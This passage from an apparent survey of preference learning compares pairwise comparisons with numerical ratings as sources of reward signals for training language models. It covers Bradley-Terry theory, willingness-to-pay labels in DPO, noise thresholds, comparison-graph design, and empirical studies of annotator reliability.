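Whitfill and Slocum give an example with three prompts. On one prompt, the first model avoids a critical medical error, which is worth 100 points. On the other two, the second model has better spelling and style, worth 0.2 points each time. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is better by 99.6 points in total.

The theorem matters only if training forces a trade-off between prompts. If some available model gave the best response to every prompt, both developers would want it, and knowing how the responses rank would be enough. To see whether trade-offs occur in practice, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO). The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples rose. Training therefore made some predictions worse while improving others, though another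 available model might still have done well on all of them.

The theorem also covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. A developer with two finished models could learn which is better from a single further ordinal comparison, by asking an annotator to choose between the models as a whole. This would be hard in practice, because Whitfill and Slocum estimate that an annotator might need weeks to decide between two real models.

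### Whether mistakes reveal the gaps

The theorem doesn't rule out learning reward gaps from noisy comparisons. Real annotators make mistakes, and a Bradley-Terry learner infers the gaps from how often they do. If the Bradley-Terry model is right and annotators are equally reliable on every prompt, unlimited votes on each pair determine all the gaps. The two developers in the proof would then produce different data, because the one who cares more about the medical question would make fewer mistakes on it.

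Whitfill and Slocum answer that how often people make a choice can be a very poor measure of how much the choice matters. Suppose the responses in one pair differ only by an obvious spelling error, and in another pair only one response gives dangerous medical advice. If 99% of people pick the better response in each pair, the Bradley-Terry model assigns both pairs a reward gap of 4.6. The frequency measures how easily people can tell which response is better.

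This objection is sound, and more votes would not help, because both pairs would still get 99%. Frequencies can be informative when the differences are of the same kind. For example, a six-minute delay is both worse than a one-minute delay and easier to notice. Frequencies are least trustworthy for comparing unlike things, such as spelling and safety, which is the comparison a developer needs for trade-offs between prompts.

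Whitfill and Slocum have two further arguments against the reply, both weaker. The first is that a data set usually contains only one vote on each pair, so nobody can observe a frequency. But a reward model pools similar pairs, as the robot's learner did in estimating one penalty from many clips with bumps. The second is that the gaps their annotators reported did not follow the logistic curve, which they took as evidence against Bradley-Terry. But in that model the logistic curve describes the noise in judging one pair, not how gaps vary from pair to pair. That variation depends on which responses are in the data set.

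Pooling different people's comparisons creates a separate problem, because the share who choose A over B doesn't determine how much more they value A on average. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that noise in people's choices doesn't solve this unless the probability of choosing an option rises linearly with the gap in value, which it doesn't under the Bradley-Terry model. For example, if everyone values A 1 point above B, A gets 73% of the votes under this model. A also gets 73% if half of the people value it 5 points above B and the other half value it 0.1 points below, even though the average gap is then 2.45 points.

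In the same way, a 50% vote can come from people who are all indifferent or from two camps with strong opposite views. One answer per person cannot separate these cases, but Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two answers per person can be enough, under mild conditions. Suppose each person answers the same question twice and makes mistakes independently. Indifferent people repeat their answer half the time, while people in two camps with gaps of 3 and −3 repeat theirs 91% of the time.

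### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose to ask for the gap directly, using a method from economics called willingness to pay. The annotator sees two responses, picks the better one, and enters the most they would be happy to spend to get it instead of the other. If it cost any more, they would rather keep the money and take the worse response. The reward model then minimizes

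(r_better − r_worse − w)²

where w is the stated amount. A version for DPO puts the log ratios of the model's probabilities in place of the rewards.

Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, made more than 25,000 of these judgements on pairs from Chatbot Arena and from Anthropic's data. They reported that adding an amount made each label take about 6 to 10% longer, though nobody timed them formally. When one response to a question about common data structures was just a spreadsheet error message, the annotator put the improvement at 6.34. The amount was 0.13 for a question about the term "nuclear family", where Whitfill and Slocum judged both responses accurate.

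These labels are relative because the annotator compares responses, and cardinal because the annotator rates how much better one is than another. If they work well, that is evidence for asking annotators how strong their preferences are, but not for having them score responses one at a time. The labels also don't determine the absolute level of reward, because adding the same constant to the rewards of all the responses to a prompt doesn't change the loss.

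Using money as the unit requires further assumptions. A 5-dollar improvement has to be worth exactly five 1-dollar improvements, even when the prompts differ. The annotators stated amounts but never paid them, and Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing earlier research that found stated and real payments are usually not very different. Since a dollar means more to some people than to others, they divided each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation. As with ratings, this works only if every annotator saw a similar mix of items. The amounts may also depend on who is asked, since an annotator who will never follow a piece of medical advice may not offer what it would be worth to a patient.

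Whitfill and Slocum first checked whether the amounts contain usable signal. A model trained on them predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on the choices. So the amounts are not just noise, and the gaps that Bradley-Terry infers are a poor substitute for them. The main experiment addresses the harder question of whether the amounts measure importance.

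In that experiment, annotators judged pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so they could feasibly be asked which model they preferred overall. They also gave a choice and an amount for each prompt. Training with the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO, which uses only the choices, did so in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where their success rates were 91.7% and 33.3%. These rates add up to more than 100% because the annotator was indifferent in 12 of the cases, and either model then counts as correct. In the other 36, training with the amounts led to the preferred model 32 times and DPO did so 4 times.

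This is direct evidence that stated amounts help with trade-offs between prompts, but the setting was favourable. Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising, and training adjusted only one number, which set the weight on each of the two models.

They then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on the full data set:

| | Ordinary DPO | DPO with amounts |
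|---|---|---|
| **Preferred response, all pairs equal** | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| **Preferred response, weighted by amount** | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| **Preferred response, differences of substance** | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| **Preferred response, differences of style** | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| **Win rate on Arena-Hard** | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training with amounts did no better on the average pair, better on the pairs that annotators valued most, and worse on style. This is what one would expect if the amounts moved effort from small improvements to large ones. The difference in win rates against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark is large in relative terms, but both rates are low and Whitfill and Slocum give no margin of error, so it is weaker evidence than the 401 cases.

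### Why ratings do not settle the gaps either

An ordinary rating from 1 to 7 is already a number, but the steps between ratings may represent unequal differences in value, even if the rater never makes a mistake. Suppose a careful rater gives a 4 to runs worth between 0 and 2, a 5 to runs worth between 2 and 4, a 6 to runs worth between 4 and 5.5, and a 7 to anything better. Runs A, B and C then get 7, 6 and 4. A learner that treats these ratings as measurements estimates that each minute lowers a run's value by 1 point and each bump lowers it by 3. The robot will then take a detour of at most three minutes to avoid bumping into somebody, though the rater would want it to take one of up to five.

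Treating the ratings as ordered categories avoids this mistake, but then even error-free ratings don't determine how large the differences in reward are. They still contain some information about the level of reward, provided the raters agree on which number means "just worth doing".

A short scale also can't record large differences in importance. On a scale from 1 to 7 with equal steps, the biggest gap is only six times the smallest, but the medical error in Whitfill and Slocum's example matters 500 times as much as a point of style. Statistical models of ordered categories can estimate unequal steps from how often raters waver between neighbouring ratings, but this again assumes that people waver less when more is at stake.

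## How much less noisy must comparisons be to beat ratings?

A developer can turn ratings into comparisons but not comparisons into ratings, which seems to show that ratings are better. Processing a data set can't add information about what it measures, a result known in information theory as the data-processing inequality. So if a developer reduces ratings to a ranking, an estimate from the ranking can't be better than the best estimate from the ratings.

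Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, point out that the argument holds for comparisons that a computer derives from ratings. It extends to comparisons that people make only on the premise that people silently score each item and report which score is higher. When the researchers tested this premise on online workers, it failed, because direct comparisons mostly contained fewer errors than comparisons derived from ratings. Comparisons can therefore be better than ratings, but only if they are less noisy by enough to make up for carrying less information.

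### Two runs with nearly equal returns

Suppose a rating is the run's return plus bell-curve noise with variance s². One rating each of runs A and B gives an estimate of the gap between them, with variance 2s². A comparer perceives the gap with noise of variance t² and reports only whether it is positive or negative, as in Thurstone's model. To see how much that answer is worth, suppose the runs are almost equal and n people compare them:

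1. If the true gap grows by a small amount g, the chance of picking A grows by 0.40 × g/t, because 0.40 is the height of the standard bell curve at its centre.
2. The share of votes for A has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5/n, or 0.25/n.
3. Turning that share back into a gap means dividing it by 0.40/t, so the estimated gap has a variance of 0.25/n × (t/0.40)², or about 1.57t²/n.

Each comparison therefore gives as much information as a direct measurement of the gap with variance 1.57t². The difference between two ratings has variance 2s², so a comparison is more informative when t² is below about 1.27s².

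If people compared runs by silently scoring each one and subtracting, t² would be 2s², and the comparison would have a variance of 3.14s² against 2s² for the ratings. It would keep 64% of the information because it reports only the sign of the difference. To match the ratings, t² would have to be 36% lower than 2s². Seeing the runs side by side could lower it that much if it makes the two impressions correlated. In Thurstone's general law, a correlation of about 0.36 would be enough.

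### When the gap is wide

Comparisons lose value quickly as the gap grows, because nearly everyone gives the same answer:

| True gap | Better run wins | Information, compared with a gap of zero | A comparison beats two ratings if t² is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 50% | 100% | 1.27s² |
| **t** | 84% | 69% | 0.88s² |
| **2t** | 98% | 21% | 0.26s² |
| **3t** | 99.9% | 2% | 0.03s² |

A comparer can therefore be too accurate to reveal the size of a gap well. For a given gap, the answers reveal most about its size when t is about 0.63 times the gap, so that people pick the better run 94% of the time. With less noise, mistakes become too rare to measure. Even at the best noise level, a pair of ratings gives a better estimate if the gap is more than about 1.1s. For example, runs A and C have true returns of 6 and 1, a gap of 5 points. If the noise in the staff's ratings has a standard deviation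 of 1 point, their ratings measure that gap better than any comparer could by comparing the two runs directly. A perfect comparer shows only the order, which is why the theorem of Whitfill and Slocum on trade-offs between prompts applies even to answers without errors.

Less noise always helps if the only question is which run is better. The value of close pairs also depends on why the vote is close. Xing notes that an evenly split vote may carry almost no information when annotators have missed a real difference.

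### Counting answers or minutes

The calculation matched one comparison with two ratings because both require looking at two runs. A developer who pays per answer could buy two comparisons for the price of two ratings. The threshold then doubles to 2.55s² for nearly equal runs, and comparisons beat ratings even if people make them by scoring each run in their heads and subtracting.

More generally, if a comparison takes k times as long as a rating, comparisons give more information per minute when t² is below 2.55s²/k. For video clips, k may be close to 2, since the annotator has to watch both, but for pictures that can be judged at a glance it may be closer to 1. If a developer reports only that one method is "more efficient", the claim could therefore be right or wrong on the same data, depending on whether efficiency is measured per answer, per minute or per item viewed.

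### Many items

Shah and colleagues extended the problem to d items and n answers. Ratings are spread evenly over the items and comparisons evenly over all the pairs, and the true values lie between −B and B. The average squared error per item for ratings is

d × s²/n

For comparisons, the smallest error that any method can guarantee lies between

0.0008κ × d × t²/n and (5/κ²) × d × t²/n

where κ = Φ(2B/t) × (1 − Φ(2B/t)). This is the probability of a right answer times the probability of a wrong one for the widest possible gap.

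In both cases the error doubles when the number of items doubles and halves when the number of answers doubles. Which method is better therefore depends on the two noise levels and the range of values, but not on the number of items or answers. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved the same for a wider class of models that includes Bradley-Terry. They also showed that asking people to pick the best of several items changes the constants but not the scaling, as long as the number of items offered stays small. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) fits this pattern for ratings, bounding the squared error in learned reward gaps by a quantity that grows with the variance of the ratings and shrinks roughly in proportion to their number.

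Shah and colleagues therefore advise collecting a few answers of each kind on questions with known answers, measuring the noise, and then choosing ratings or comparisons. But their theorem doesn't help much with that choice, because its bounds are so far apart. κ is at most 1/4, so the upper bound is at least 400,000 times the lower one. The upper bound also grows without limit as t approaches zero, for the reason given above. Even with t chosen to minimize the upper bound, the theorem guarantees a win for comparisons only if the standard deviation of a rating is more than 33 times B, which would make the ratings nearly worthless.

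The true constant is much smaller than the upper bound allows. When B and t were both 1, the bound allowed a constant of about 10,000, but the constants in the 2015 simulations were between 0 and 9. For items of nearly equal value, the large-sample calculation for two runs also applies and gives an error of about 0.79 × d × t²/n. With many items and equal numbers of answers, comparisons therefore have a smaller error than ratings when t² is below 1.27s².

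That is stricter than the 2.55s² threshold for two items, because a rating of run A helps place A against every other run, while a comparison of A with B mostly helps place those two. If we count the budget in items viewed, the threshold for many items halves again, to about 0.64s². Comparisons then beat ratings only if their noise variance is below roughly a third of what subtracting two silent scores would produce.

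### Which pairs to compare

These results assume that people compare every pair equally often. A comparison measures only the difference between two items. If nobody has compared two items directly, their difference has to be estimated from a chain of other comparisons, and errors add up along the chain. If no chain connects two groups of items, the difference between the groups is unknown.

Suppose the staff have recordings of 20 runs with nearly equal returns, 10 from Monday and 10 from Tuesday. The table shows how four plans with the same total number of comparisons affect the variance of the estimated gap between two runs. For each plan, we use the two runs that are hardest to connect.

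| Plan | Different pairs compared | Variance, compared with using all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **All pairs** | 190 | 1 |
| **Every run against one reference run** | 19 | 2 |
| **All pairs within each day, and one pair across days** | 91 | 6.7 |
| **A chain in which each run meets the next** | 19 | 19 |

Mathematicians call the third plan a dumbbell or barbell graph. Its weak point is the single pair that spans the two days, because everything known about how Monday compares with Tuesday depends on it. With 910 comparisons, that pair gets only ten.

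Shah and colleagues use an eigenvalue of a matrix that records which pairs people compare to measure how well a plan connects the items. When people compare all pairs, the total squared error over d items is of order d²/n. For the dumbbell and the chain, it is at least of order d³/n in the worst case, so their disadvantage relative to comparing all pairs grows with the number of items.

Comparing all pairs of d items takes at least d(d − 1)/2 answers, which is nearly half a million for 1,000 items. A sparse expander needs far fewer because it compares each item with only a few others, with the pairs spread so that no large group is nearly cut off from the rest. Its error is of the same order as with all pairs, and the minimum number of comparisons is only a fixed multiple of d. The researchers also tested five plans for choosing pairs on online workers, with 140 people for each of three estimation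 tasks. The errors broadly followed the theory, with all pairs doing best and the chain worst.

Comparisons between runs of similar quality are the most informative, but comparing each run only with those closest to it in quality links the runs in a chain, and errors add up along the chain. Ratings avoid this problem if all the raters use the scale in the same way, because each rating places a run directly on the common scale.

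### When ratings are biased

The models so far assume that ratings scatter evenly around the true value. Ji and colleagues studied how a distorted scale affects learning, letting the average rating be any function of the true value that preserves order. The learner gets a fixed set of ratings and picks an action for each situation. Its shortfall is the reward it loses by not picking the best actions.

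In their example, the average rating is the square of the true reward. Suppose two options are worth 0 and 0.1, so their average ratings are 0 and 0.01. If a single rating has a standard deviation of about 1, the average of n ratings is accurate to about 1/√n. A learner then needs on the order of 10,000 ratings to detect the gap of 0.01, whereas about 100 would be enough if average ratings equaled rewards. In general, a learner with n ratings can detect rating gaps of order n^(−1/2), which near zero correspond to reward gaps of order n^(−1/4). Halving the shortfall therefore takes 16 times as many ratings, compared with four times as many if ratings were unbiased.

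This is a fairly special worst case. The square is flat only near zero. Near the top of the scale its slope is almost 2, so good options become easier to tell apart. The worst case also requires ratings to stay noisy where the scale is flat. In the paper's worked example, the noise shrinks with the square of the reward, so a learner can still tell two poor options apart at the ordinary rate.

Another theorem concerns data that cover the best action well but others hardly at all. The usual precaution is to subtract a penalty from each action's average rating, with a larger penalty for actions with fewer ratings. Ji and colleagues prove that the learner can still fall short of the best action by a constant amount, however large the data set. Their example has n² actions but only n ratings, so most bad actions have no rating and the rest usually have one. Some of those single ratings are very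 high by luck, and when the noise has long tails, a penalty based only on the variance is too small to offset them.

They also prove that a learner that knows the shape of the noise can set a large enough penalty and succeed, though still at the slower rate. So the failure comes from not knowing the shape of the noise, not from the distorted scale. Because the number of bad actions grows with the data set, the proof of failure doesn't identify any one problem that ratings can never solve.

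For Bradley-Terry comparisons, by contrast, the shortfall shrinks at the faster rate of n^(−1/2), under a similar condition on coverage. The constant in this bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of situation-action pairs, and for 100 pairs and rewards between 0 and 1, it includes a factor of about 22,000. More importantly, the Bradley-Terry model includes no bias, so the result compares biased ratings with unbiased comparisons.

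### The same bias in both

Ji and colleagues then gave the comparers the same distorted scale as the raters, by putting the biased rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula. For two options with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the number of ratings needed to find the better one is less than 0.25s² times the number of comparisons, where s² is the variance of the rating noise. Finding the better option therefore takes fewer ratings than comparisons whenever s² is at most 4.

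The 4 comes from loose bounds on the probability of error. When two options are nearly equal, a Bradley-Terry comparison is as informative as a measurement of the gap with variance 4, so n comparisons give a variance of 4/n. Splitting n ratings between the options gives a variance of 4s²/n, so equal numbers of ratings and comparisons are equally informative when s² = 1. Ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, so under these assumptions they are always more informative than the same number of comparisons.

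Ratings win because the comparer is assumed to be careless. With rewards between 0 and 1 and no rationality parameter, the Bradley-Terry formula describes someone who picks the best possible option over the worst only 73% of the time. With a rationality parameter of 10, that person almost never gets this choice wrong, and the break-even variance falls to 0.01. Comparisons are then better when the standard deviation of a rating exceeds a tenth of the scale, which is plausible for human raters.

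Ji and colleagues conclude that comparisons have a theoretical advantage largely because they are modelled as less biased and less noisy than ratings. This follows from their results. They add that people's comparisons probably are less biased and less noisy, since comparisons do well in practice. That inference is reasonable but indirect, because comparisons might do well for other reasons.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, identify one such reason. Given numerical ratings of several responses to each prompt, they ask whether a learner should fit the ratings or the differences between them. In their model, a rating contains a part that depends on the response and a part that depends only on the prompt. For example, raters might give low scores to every answer to a dull question. A learner that fits the raw ratings has to account for the dullness too, and if it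 can't, some error may remain however many ratings it gets. Subtracting two ratings for the same prompt cancels the part that depends only on the prompt.

A developer can therefore get part of the benefit of comparisons without asking anyone to compare. But if the responses to a prompt have very similar features, subtraction removes most of the signal and leaves the noise. For models that are linear in known features, Lee and colleagues find that differences do better when the prompt effects are large, while raw ratings can do better when they are small.

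### Coarse scales

The theorems of Shah and Ji treat a rating as a number that can take any value, but many real ratings have two levels. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) studies approvals without noise. Every user agrees on the order of the items, and each approves all the items above a personal threshold unknown to the researcher. A user's approvals separate two items only if that user's threshold falls between them.

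The first user splits the items into two groups, and each later user may split a group further. Putting nearly all of d items in the right order takes on the order of d² users, while a sorting algorithm needs about d log d comparisons. For 100 items, ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 users versus roughly 660 comparisons. Nobody makes mistakes in this model, so the difference comes entirely from the coarse scale and the unknown thresholds.

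The result is somewhat unfair to approvals. They need so many users because some items happen to lie extremely close together, and few users have a threshold that falls between them. If the d items were evenly spaced, about d log d users would be enough. The noiseless comparer orders even the closest pairs at once, but real people would do little better than chance on them. Placing each item within a few ranks of its true position takes only about as many users as items.

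A noisy yes-or-no rating is much like a comparison with a fixed standard, so it also gives less information when the item is far from that standard. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) observes that cheap ratings give a quick rough picture but fail to separate the top items, because every item is judged against the same reference point. An item two noise units above the standard gets a thumbs-up 98% of the time, so its ratings do little to distinguish it from an even better one. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) makes the same point and suggests moving gradually from ratings to comparisons as it becomes clear which items are in contention.

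### When the learner chooses the pairs

A learner that can choose each pair after seeing earlier answers avoids much of the loss from wide gaps. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) studies such a learner, whose goal is to find good options while losing little reward along the way. Under Bradley-Terry, a comparison across the widest gap can be thousands of times less informative than one between equals. If rewards run from −5 to 5, the constant that measures this is above 22,000, and in many earlier guarantees it multiplied the whole loss.

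Their algorithm picks the two options with the highest total estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty about the gap between their rewards. As it learns, it increasingly compares good options with each other, where the gaps are small and the answers informative. The large constant then applies only to a part of the loss that grows more slowly, so it matters less over a long run. The researchers conclude that learning from comparisons is as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards.

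That conclusion is about how the loss grows with the number of rounds, and it takes the comparer's noise as given. It is consistent with the two-run calculation, in which a comparison between equally good runs still discards 36% of the information in the perceived gap.

A single noise level may also be too crude to describe errors in comparisons. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) trained agents on comparisons of which 25% were wrong. Training collapsed when the errors fell on clear and close pairs alike, but the errors did hardly any harm when they were concentrated near ties or came from a bias towards one position. Flipping a quarter of all answers halves the signal, because the wrong 25% cancel out 25 of the 75 percentage points that are correct, while errors near ties leave the average direction of learning intact. Two groups of annotators with the same error rate can therefore produce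 comparisons that differ greatly in usefulness.

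## Are people more reliable when they compare than when they rate?

In most studies that test both methods, people agree more and make fewer mistakes when they compare than when they rate. The gap varies widely, though, and in several studies the comparisons also had the advantage of more data.

### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah and colleagues ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk to find out whether people compare by scoring each item in their heads. Each task had 100 workers, who earned 20 cents each, and chance decided whether a worker rated or compared. Raters entered a number for every item:

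- the quality of a product's tagline
- the share of a box that a circle filled
- the number of misspelled words in a paragraph
- the age of a person in a photograph
- the distance between two American cities
- the frequency of a piano note
- the relevance of an image to the search query "Internet"

Comparers saw the same items in pairs and picked the one with the higher number. To measure both groups the same way, the researchers turned each rater's consecutive answers into choices and counted a tie as half an error. Taglines and search results have no right answer, so for those two tasks "error" means how often workers disagreed.

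| | Error, comparing | Error, rating | Time, comparing | Time, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Taglines** | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| **Circles** | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| **Spelling** | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| **Ages** | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| **Distances** | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| **Piano notes** | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| **Search results** | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

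People made fewer errors when comparing than when rating in all seven tasks. If the two methods were equally accurate, the same method would have fewer errors in all seven only about once in 64 times. Some of the differences within individual tasks are less certain. The one for spelling comes from about 200 answers of each kind and could easily be due to chance.

The three largest gaps were for circles, distances and piano notes, where raters had to give a percentage, a distance or a frequency. Few people know what 440 hertz sounds like, but most can hear which of two notes is higher. Part of the gap may therefore come from unfamiliar units, which aren't a problem for someone scoring a response from 1 to 10. The gaps were only 2 and 5 percentage points for taglines and search results, which are probably the tasks most like judging a language model's responses.

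*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) re-analyzed six of the tasks and found that comparers' answers differed most clearly from the converted ratings in the more subjective tasks (ages, search results and taglines). But this difference doesn't show that either group was more reliable.

The times in the table are medians for a whole task. The answer counts in the re-analysis imply that each worker saw each item in only one pair, so comparers gave half as many answers as raters. Per answer, comparing was faster for spelling (36 seconds against 66 for rating) and distances (about 11 against 19), equally fast for piano notes (13 seconds for both), and slower for taglines (50 against 34).

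### Pooling five workers

Fewer errors per answer don't guarantee a better final estimate, so Shah and colleagues also drew five raters and five comparers at random, 100 times. Each time, they estimated the value of every item once by averaging the ratings and once by fitting Thurstone's model to the comparisons. They could do this for only three of the tasks. In the age task, for example, no chain of comparisons linked all the photographs.

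| | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, rating | Rank agreement, comparing | Rank agreement, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spelling** | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| **Distances** | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| **Piano notes** | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

Rank agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the estimates put the items in the right order and about 0 if the order is random. Comparisons did clearly better than ratings on distances. Ratings had the lower squared error on spelling, but the difference of 0.008 is much smaller than the standard deviation between draws, which was 0.12 for comparisons and 0.21 for ratings. The difference for piano notes is also well within a spread of that size.

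The people who compared did this with half as many answers. But before measuring the error, Shah and colleagues rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1, as if they already knew the range of the true values, which comparisons alone would not have given them.

### Judging against the last item

To explain why comparing might be easier, Shah and colleagues cite *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005). The paper reviews experiments in which people learn to number a set of items, such as ten tones from softest to loudest, then hear one tone at a time and try to give its number.

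People are bad at placing a single item on a scale. They can tell two neighbouring tones apart almost perfectly when those are the only two, but they confuse the same tones when they belong to a larger set. Spacing the tones further apart hardly helps. For pitch, the limit is about 2.3 bits of information, equivalent to sorting tones perfectly into five groups. For the strength of a smell, it is 1.5 bits, or about three groups. A scale from 1 to 100 may therefore record far fewer than 100 distinct levels.

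People's answers also shift towards the previous item and, more weakly, away from earlier ones. If a rater watches the delivery robot's run C, which is poor, just before run B, the shift towards C would lower B's score.

Stewart and colleagues propose that people rate an item by judging how it differs from the previous one, not by using a lasting inner scale. Raters combine this difference with the previous item's number, which the experimenter announces after each answer. If the last tone was a 4 and the new one sounds three steps louder, they answer 7. On this account, raters are also making comparisons, but with an item that is no longer present.

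Other psychologists dispute this. In *Is absolute identification always relative?*, Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007) objected that the model predicts people's answers well but not how long they take. They had also found that people are more accurate after a large jump between items, which the model did not seem to predict. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict this when fitted to individual trials, though it underestimates the effect. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* presents two further experiments as evidence against the model.

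The influence of earlier items is much better established than the explanation for it. *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, by the same three psychologists, found strong effects even when people only sorted items into categories, as annotators do when they approve or disapprove. These experiments used simple items that vary in one respect, such as tones, so the effect could be larger or smaller for a page of text.

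### Scores that drift and bunch

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked online workers to rate how positive or negative words and phrases are, from −4 to 4. The workers rated 180 of the terms twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. In 37% of cases the second rating differed from the first, by an average of 1.27 points. Changes became more common as the interval grew.

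People also use different parts of the scale. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to score Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. Although the experts could consult reference paintings for the levels of the scale at any time, each expert's average score ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of paintings they scored 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Each expert judged only one of three categories of painting, which may explain some of the difference in averages but probably not such a wide range in how often they gave extreme scores.

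People can give two items the same score even on a fine scale. Yannakakis and Hallam (2011), in *Rating vs. Preference*, had 76 children play different versions of a physical game. The children rated each version for fun, from 0 to 10 in half-point steps, and after every two versions said which was more fun. In 35 of 105 pairs, both versions got the same rating.

Each child played a pair in both orders, so the researchers could check whether the order mattered. They took the share of cases in which the game played first won both times and subtracted the share in which the game played second won both times. The difference was −0.38 for ratings, a significant preference for the game played second, and −0.10 for comparisons, which could be due to chance.

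A second study, with 36 adults and seven feelings such as boredom and excitement, had less clear results. Order significantly affected ratings for four of the feelings and comparisons for none. But across all seven feelings, the effect was small and about equal for ratings (−0.09) and comparisons (−0.11).

### A second item or a simpler answer

The advantage of comparing could come from seeing a second item or from giving a simpler answer. Yannakakis and Martínez (2015), in *Grounding Truth via Ordinal Annotation*, found that a simpler answer and a relative question may both help. Four annotators recorded the emotions of people in five videos. With one tool, they continuously moved a dot to show how pleasant and how intense the emotion was. With the other, they clicked one of eight buttons whenever the emotion changed, for example towards "more pleasant".

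Agreement was higher with the buttons than with the dot. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, reached 0.41 for pleasantness with the buttons. When the researchers treated the buttons as eight labels and ignored the direction of change, alpha fell to between 0.27 and 0.29, which was still higher than with the dot. Having fewer options therefore seems to account for part of the gain. For intensity, most of the gain disappeared when they converted the dot's movements into rises and falls. These results are only suggestive because the study had four annotators and five videos.

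*Ratings are overrated!*, a review by the same researchers, recommends this kind of conversion for any existing ratings, as long as nobody compares one person's ratings with another's.

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) separated the two explanations more cleanly. Professional translators judged news translations, some of them by GPT-4, in three ways. They marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or said on a five-point scale which of two translations was better, without marking errors. Marking errors gives each translation its own score, so the first two methods differ only in whether the translators could see a second translation. The same three translators judged each text in all three ways.

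| Agreement on the better translation (alpha) | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Choice, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese to English** | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| **English to German** | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Agreement was highest when translators saw both translations and scored each one. Choosing the better translation without marking errors produced only slightly more agreement than scoring one translation at a time. In this study, seeing both translations improved agreement more than replacing scores with a simple choice did.

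One likely reason is that two translations often share a mistake. Translators marked shared errors consistently 27% of the time when they saw one Chinese-to-English translation at a time, and 67.5% of the time when they saw both. All the levels of agreement are low, partly because Song and colleagues deliberately paired systems of similar quality. They estimate that simply choosing the better translation costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, so it may still be better value.

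### Best and worst of four

Kiritchenko and Mohammad also collected best-and-worst choices for all 3,207 of their terms, showing workers four terms at a time. A term's score was the percentage of times workers picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative.

The researchers then split the answers at random into two halves, computed scores from each half and measured how well the two rankings matched. With about 32,000 answers in each half, the average rank correlation was 0.98 for best-and-worst choices and 0.95 for ratings. The difference was much larger for some phrases that are hard to place on a scale. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-and-worst choices and 0.17 for ratings.

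Best-and-worst choices needed three answers per term to reach the reliability of 0.95 that ratings reached with ten. But each of those answers required a worker to read four terms, so workers read slightly more overall, at 12 terms for every term in the set compared with ten for ratings. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure which question takes more effort.

### Exam essays and adaptive pairing

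Exam researchers have examiners compare essays in pairs, a method they call comparative judgement. In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) had 23 judges compare 564 geography essays and reported a reliability of 0.97 out of 1.

The usual measure is scale separation reliability, the share of the variance in the estimated scores that is not due to error. If the scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared standard error is 0.12, the reliability is 3.88/4, or 0.97.

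Whitehouse and Pollitt used adaptive pairing, in which software uses the results so far to match essays of similar quality. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, examined the repeated claims of very high reliability for this method. The problem is easiest to see if the judges toss a coin for every pair, so that the true reliability is zero:

1. Some essays win their first few comparisons by luck and get high estimates.
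2. The software matches them with other early winners.
3. They win about half of these comparisons, as a good essay would against good opponents, so their estimates stay high.
4. The estimates end up widely spread, and the formula treats much of that spread as real differences in quality.

With random pairing, the lucky essays would then be compared with average ones, win half the time and move back to the middle of the ranking. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) warns that adaptive pairing can dramatically increase the bias in the estimates, which inflates reliability figures, and that the usual statistical corrections don't solve this. One company, Digital Assess, made its pairing less adaptive because of such concerns. Developers of a reward learner that picks pairs using its own estimates could overestimate its reliability for the same reason.

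A safer check is to have two groups of judges compare separately chosen pairs and see whether their scores agree, since luck in one group won't carry over to the other. *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, by Kinnear, Jones and Davies, reports that this form of split-halves reliability is also widely used.

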